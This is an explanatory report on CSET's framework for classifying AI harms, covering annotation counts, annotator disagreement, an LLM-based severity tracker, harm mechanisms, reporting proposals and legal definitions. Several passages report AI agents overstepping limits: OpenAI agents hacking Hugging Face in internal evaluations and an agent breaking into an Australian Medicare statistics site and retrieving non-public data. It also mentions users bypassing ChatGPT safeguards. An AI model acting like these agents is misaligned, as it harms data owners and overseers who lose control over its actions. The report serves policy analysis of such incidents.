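| Sex | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Nation of origin, citizenship or immigrant status | 12 | 10 | 83% |

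Counting every annotated education incident as an AI harm, without applying CSET's definition, would more than double CSET's figure. The charts do not show which condition the other nine education incidents failed, and there are too few cases to guess at a reason. Classifying just two more incidents as AI harm would have raised the share from 40 to 53 percent.

Incidents with a recorded basis of differential treatment met the definition more often than incidents in most sectors, probably because evidence of unequal treatment largely establishes that a describable group was harmed. The remaining questions are whether the system was AI and whether its behavior contributed to the harm.

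None of these figures is a rate of harm. Transportation has almost twice as many qualifying incidents as health and social work would have if all but four of the health and social work cases had qualified, but that doesn't show whether a self-driving car is more dangerous than a diagnostic tool. To compare them, an analyst would need to know how much people use each one. Adding up the sector figures also doesn't give the total number of incidents, because one incident can belong to several sectors.

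CSET also did not choose the incidents at random. Hoffmann acknowledges that they were not representative even of the AIID at the time, and drew a separate random sample of 200 for later research. A random sample would still have been skewed toward newsworthy stories and English-language reports, because the database itself is. More than 99 percent of its reports were in English in March 2023. The database also has few incidents from before deployment, because developers seldom publish them. Hoffmann suspects that it underrepresents the less spectacular harms that occur when a working system is used in the wrong setting. The reports also vary in quality and detail, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident view*, which uses the same reports.

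Incidents also vary in how much harm they cover. One entry may describe a single accident, while another combines many related cases because journalists reported them as one story. The Dutch scandal counts as one incident in the total for public administration, just as a single wrongly refused benefit would.

### Disagreement between annotators

Paeth and colleagues say the eight questions about the setting helped reduce disagreement by focusing annotators on the essential details, but did not end it. They do not report how often two annotators disagreed, with or without the questions, so readers cannot tell how much the questions helped. If disagreement was common, a difference of a few incidents between sectors might reflect who did the annotating.

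The AI Incident Database has separate sets of fields for individual annotators, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. Anyone with access to the annotators' answers could calculate how often they agree on each field. The fields on intangible harms and on the link between the AI and the harm would be the most useful to check first.

Paeth and colleagues report that it is often hard to tell whether an intangible harm occurred or only could have occurred, a difficulty that better instructions may not remove. CSET merges events and issues so annotators do not have to choose between them, but users of the data cannot separate the two afterward. Merging them can also overstate how much annotators agree, because two annotators might both answer "yes" when one believes that a group suffered harm and the other believes that it was only at risk.

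### The end of annotation

CSET developed and applied the taxonomy between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since discontinued the work, according to the notes in an online repository that it opened in 2023 and later updated (CSET, 2023). In the notes, CSET gives the total as "nearly 300" incidents. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET classifications in the AIID, and Hoffmann gave the figure as "more than 200" in 2025.

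The two lower figures are consistent with each other. The higher one probably includes incidents that CSET had begun to annotate but had not gone through review and publication, although none of the three sources explains the difference. Continued annotation is unlikely to explain it, because Paeth and colleagues were still working on their paper in August 2024, two months after CSET stopped annotating. The safer number for anyone using the public data is 214.

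When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the AIID held just over 750 incidents, and CSET had annotated more than a quarter of them. In October 2025, Hoffmann put the total at more than 1,200, so the 214 annotated incidents made up less than 18 percent.

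## How the framework has been used in research and policy

Hoffmann and Frase acknowledged in 2023 that their framework doesn't measure how severe a harm is or how far it spreads. It classifies both a scraped knee and a death as harm to physical health, and it counts a biased hiring tool as one incident whether the tool rejects ten applicants or ten thousand. A regulator needs both measures to decide which harms to address first. The main attempt to add one of them came from outside CSET.

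### Rating severity

The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, uses a large language model to rate the severity of each incident in the AIID. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original method. The model first reads all the reports on an incident, summarizes them and lists the harms by type. It then rates each harm using only that list, because commentary in the reports had contributed to wrong classifications. The tool also stores a short reason for every decision so people can trace mistakes.

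The original scale had ten categories. Five cover material harm to infrastructure, property, finances, the environment and people's bodies. The other five are toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, violations of human or civil rights, damage to democratic norms, and loss of privacy. Mylius credits the CSET taxonomy, but that taxonomy has no privacy category. The ten categories are much closer to the general framework's suggested list, so the tracker is in effect another customization of the framework, with severity added.

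The current scale has thirteen categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. The three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, harm to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a large number of negligible ratings does not mean there were many small harms. The levels are also not equivalent across categories. Each category gets a single rating that does not separate severity from the number of people affected, so a reader cannot tell grave harm to one person from milder harm to many.

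The advantage of automation is that it can cover more incidents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents, compared with the 214 with CSET annotations.

The tool's severity ratings are rough. Spot-checks in 2025 suggested that they differed from a human's by one or two points on a five-point scale in about 20 percent of incidents, and by much more in a few. Errors were more common when a rating depended on a report's wording than when it depended on quantities. CSET's annotators similarly had more trouble with intangible harm.

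The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test that compared language models with human experts at classifying incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified the same 10 incidents separately, using only the reports. They then settled their disagreements, and the team compared eight models' answers with the agreed ones. The team measured agreement on severity with a statistic that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, and that penalizes large gaps more than small ones. The two experts scored only 0.31 against each other, which counts as "fair" on the usual scale. Several models scored at least that high against the agreed answers.

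That baseline is low, and the comparison slightly favors the models. The human score compares two individuals who each made some mistakes, while the models are scored against answers that two people had already discussed and corrected. Scoring a third expert against the same agreed answers would be fairer. The team also classified incidents by their risk level under EU law, and four of the eight models did worse than chance on this task. After the team rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the human baseline on every classification, but it was tested on the same 10 incidents the team had used to revise the instructions. The team plans a larger study with some incidents held back for checking. The pilot covered only ten types of harm and did not test the three new ones.

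The human score is perhaps the more useful result. If two experts with the same reports and instructions agree this little, Hoffmann and Frase were probably right to leave a severity scale out of the first version.

The 2026 World Disasters Report and TIME have both used the tracker to report trends. In TIME, Booth found that reports of malicious actors using AI had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. But those groupings come from MIT's list of AI risks, not from the harm categories that the tracker took from CSET.

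### Six mechanisms of harm

CSET used its annotations to study how AI leads to harm. In the 2025 study of harm mechanisms, Hoffmann reexamined the more than 200 annotated incidents and found six recurring patterns in the chain of harm, CSET's term for the series of events between a system's deployment and the harm.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Online marketplaces allegedly rigged their search results to favor their own products |
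| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system that its developer meant for something else | Users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker interferes with the system | Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained instructions for crimes |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, breaks down or produces biased output | An Arkansas program miscalculated home care for more than 19 percent of its beneficiaries |
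| Failures of human oversight | The people supervising the system do not correct it | Voice recognition flagged 97 percent of the recordings from an English test as suspicious, staff declared more than half of those invalid, and the UK canceled visas |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm in the setting where people use it | A gunfire detector sent Chicago police out about 70 times a day, and they reached emergency callers later |

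Hoffmann then sorted the random sample of 200 incidents from the AIID. AI failures played a part in 89 of them. In 48, Hoffmann could not tell harmful design from misuse. (The figures for all the mechanisms do not add up to 200, since one incident can have several.)

This was a useful check that the six categories also fit newer incidents. It does not show that someone else would sort the incidents the same way, and Hoffmann reports no measure of agreement. Hoffmann also assumed that harm was unintentional where intent was unclear, so some cases of negligence or recklessness count as unintentional. This may partly explain the finding that most incidents were unintentional.

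The mechanisms are more helpful than the harm categories for choosing a remedy. Better testing might have caught the errors in the Arkansas program, but it would not have stopped the language-test reviewers from trusting an absurd result. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to work out how their models could cause serious harm, and Hoffmann suggests the list of mechanisms as a starting point.

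### Harm and capability

Hoffmann also concludes that, to date, the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities. This is an argument against policies that use computing power to decide which models need regulation. Hoffmann's evidence is a series of cases in which single-purpose systems did serious harm. These cases prove that a system doesn't have to be powerful to be harmful, but measuring the correlation would require knowing how much people use systems at each level of capability and how much harm results per use. The AIID has no usage figures. Single-purpose systems may be common in the database only because courts, welfare offices and police forces have used them for longer.

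The overall correlation could also be weak because two strong correlations offset each other. More capable systems may reduce AI failures by making fewer errors, but increase misuse by being more useful to criminals. Booth notes that deepfake incidents rose as the quality and availability of deepfakes improved rapidly.

Events in 2026 make the claim harder to maintain, because AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) carried out attacks that a program for calculating care hours could not, however badly designed. During internal evaluations, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an unreleased research prototype led the effort, and the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time to reason about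 it. Martin (2026) reports in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that agents it linked to OpenAI had used real attack techniques on public data sites while doing ordinary data retrieval.

However, the agents in the Hugging Face case were running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products, which supports another of Hoffmann's claims, that the context and governance of a system matter more than its power. The agent incidents, like the older cases, are too few to establish a correlation. But a law that covered only the most powerful models would miss the Arkansas program, and ignoring capability would leave the law with little effect on agents that can break into other people's computers.

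### Proposals for mandatory reporting

CSET has recommended the framework to policymakers since 2023. In its explainer, CSET suggests that Congress and the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security use it to work out who might be harmed and how a rule would help them. Harm that has already occurred may call for changes to the system, while a known risk in a deployed system calls for action before anyone is hurt.

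In *AI Incident Collection*, CSET researchers Heather Frase and Ren Bin Lee Dixon draw on the framework and propose several triggers for reporting incidents, including severity, the number of people affected and the sector. A death might require a quick, basic report and a fuller analysis later, while a robot vacuum cleaner stuck on the stairs would require no report.

They draw a lesson from American banking law. Banks had to file a highly structured report on any transaction above $10,000, and criminals learned to move money without triggering one. A later report on suspicious activity, with free text and categories that officials update, was harder to analyze but much more useful for detecting new schemes. The same probably applies to AI, where fixed categories work well for counting familiar harms but are poorly suited to revealing new ones.

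In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase proposed a system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. In January 2025 they specified that a mandatory report should include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the affected entities, and the context. They also want an independent agency to investigate facts that are not apparent when a report comes in. Technical data and an investigator would help establish whether the system was AI and whether the harm would have occurred without its behavior, which CSET's annotators often could not determine from news stories.

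### What the law counts

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that lawmakers had not agreed on a definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. The table compares the framework with four definitions that Sidhu and colleagues examine.

| Source and term | What it covers | Harm that has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| CSET framework, "AI harm" | Any harm with a direct link to an AI system's behavior | Included if there was a reasonable chance of it |
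| OECD, "AI incident" | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment | Not included |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment | Not included |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury after tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights, or after loss of control of the model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by the model | Included for deception that materially increases catastrophic risk |
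| New York's RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | The same as California | The same as California |

The OECD's definition is a shared reference and does not require anyone to report incidents. The EU sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's clause on deception does not apply during tests designed to provoke deception. An earlier version of New York's law would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

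The OECD and the EU include harm to which AI leads "directly or indirectly", while CSET requires a direct link. The difference is smaller in practice than in wording, because CSET's test is whether the AI's behavior made a difference to the outcome. An official's decision between the AI's output and the harm, as in the Dutch benefits scandal, does not necessarily break the link.

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's is due to take effect a year later. Booth wrote in January 2026 that the EU act also requires developers to report certain incidents, but the EU is phasing the act in by type of system, so not every provider has to meet its deadlines yet.

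None of the four definitions mentions CSET's framework or uses its division between tangible and intangible harm. Sidhu and colleagues, who survey both regulators and independent projects, describe the framework as something the AIID uses, not as part of any law. They also report that Dixon and Frase based their 2025 proposal on the OECD's definition, which they extended to near misses. Legislators seem unlikely to adopt the framework by name if CSET's own researchers start from the OECD's definition when writing for them.

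### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the internal agent lacked the usual safeguards and was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12 and emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, on September 10.

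Three of the framework's four conditions are easy to check. The agent is an AI system, its own actions gave it access, and Services Australia is an identifiable entity. It is much less clear whether there was harm, or a reasonable chance of it.

Martin reported in September that the site's own code sent visitors to an access point that needed no password, so the agent may not have hacked anything. But according to OpenAI's email, which became public later, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions. It also read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. Services Australia confirmed that the site had a vulnerability. The innocent explanation now looks less likely, although neither side had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote.

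There is little sign of tangible harm. A small test file hardly counts as property damage. The site did go offline, and CSET counts infrastructure as harmed if it becomes less effective, but the closure followed the discovery of a flaw that was there before the agent arrived. The AI Incident Database also lists a CSET taxonomy field for effects on people's access to public services, and an annotator might use it to record the closure.

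Privacy is the obvious concern with a health agency. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). On these accounts, the breach was at most a harm issue for privacy. To call it a near miss, an annotator would need evidence that the agent could have accessed personal records, and no such evidence is public so far.

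An annotator could record such an issue under privacy in the general framework. In the CSET taxonomy, the annotator would have to record it as a possible rights violation, in a field that does not separate actual from potential harm. Neither version has a separate category for the best-documented effect, the government's loss of control over non-public files. It would probably go under "other" intangible harm in the general framework.

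The breach would probably not have been reportable under the EU, California or New York definitions, even if those laws had applied in Australia. Nobody died or was injured, no serious damage is known, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. Yet the Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If legislators there want similar cases to be reported, their definition will have to cover some harm that has not happened. A deadline would matter too, because OpenAI took 29 days to send its email after documenting the breach, almost twice the 15 days that the EU and California generally allow.

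### Harms that are not incidents

Even a broad reporting law would miss harms that build up gradually, such as energy use and overreliance in education, which Hoffmann mentions. The MIT team says its severity scale does not capture diffuse harms such as the loss of jobs to AI.

If a student has a chatbot write one essay, nobody could show that the essay harmed the student, and no newspaper would report it. The harm is large if millions of students do this for years and learn less as a result, but it has no date or identifiable event. It also fails CSET's test for a direct link when an annotator applies the test to one use at a time, because removing any one essay would change almost nothing about how much the student learned. An incident database has no entry for the essays' combined effect. Energy use raises the same problem, since no single chatbot request has a noticeable effect on the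 climate.

Mylius told TIME that privacy problems, the erosion of rights and misinformation are less obvious case by case but add up to significant harm. An incident database may hold a few examples of each and still give a poor idea of the total. One open problem that Sidhu and colleagues list is how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or many separate deployments.

More monitoring by AI companies would help only a little, because a company can see what students ask its chatbot but not what they fail to learn. Researchers would have to compare whole groups instead, for example exam results in schools where students use chatbots a lot and in schools where they seldom do.
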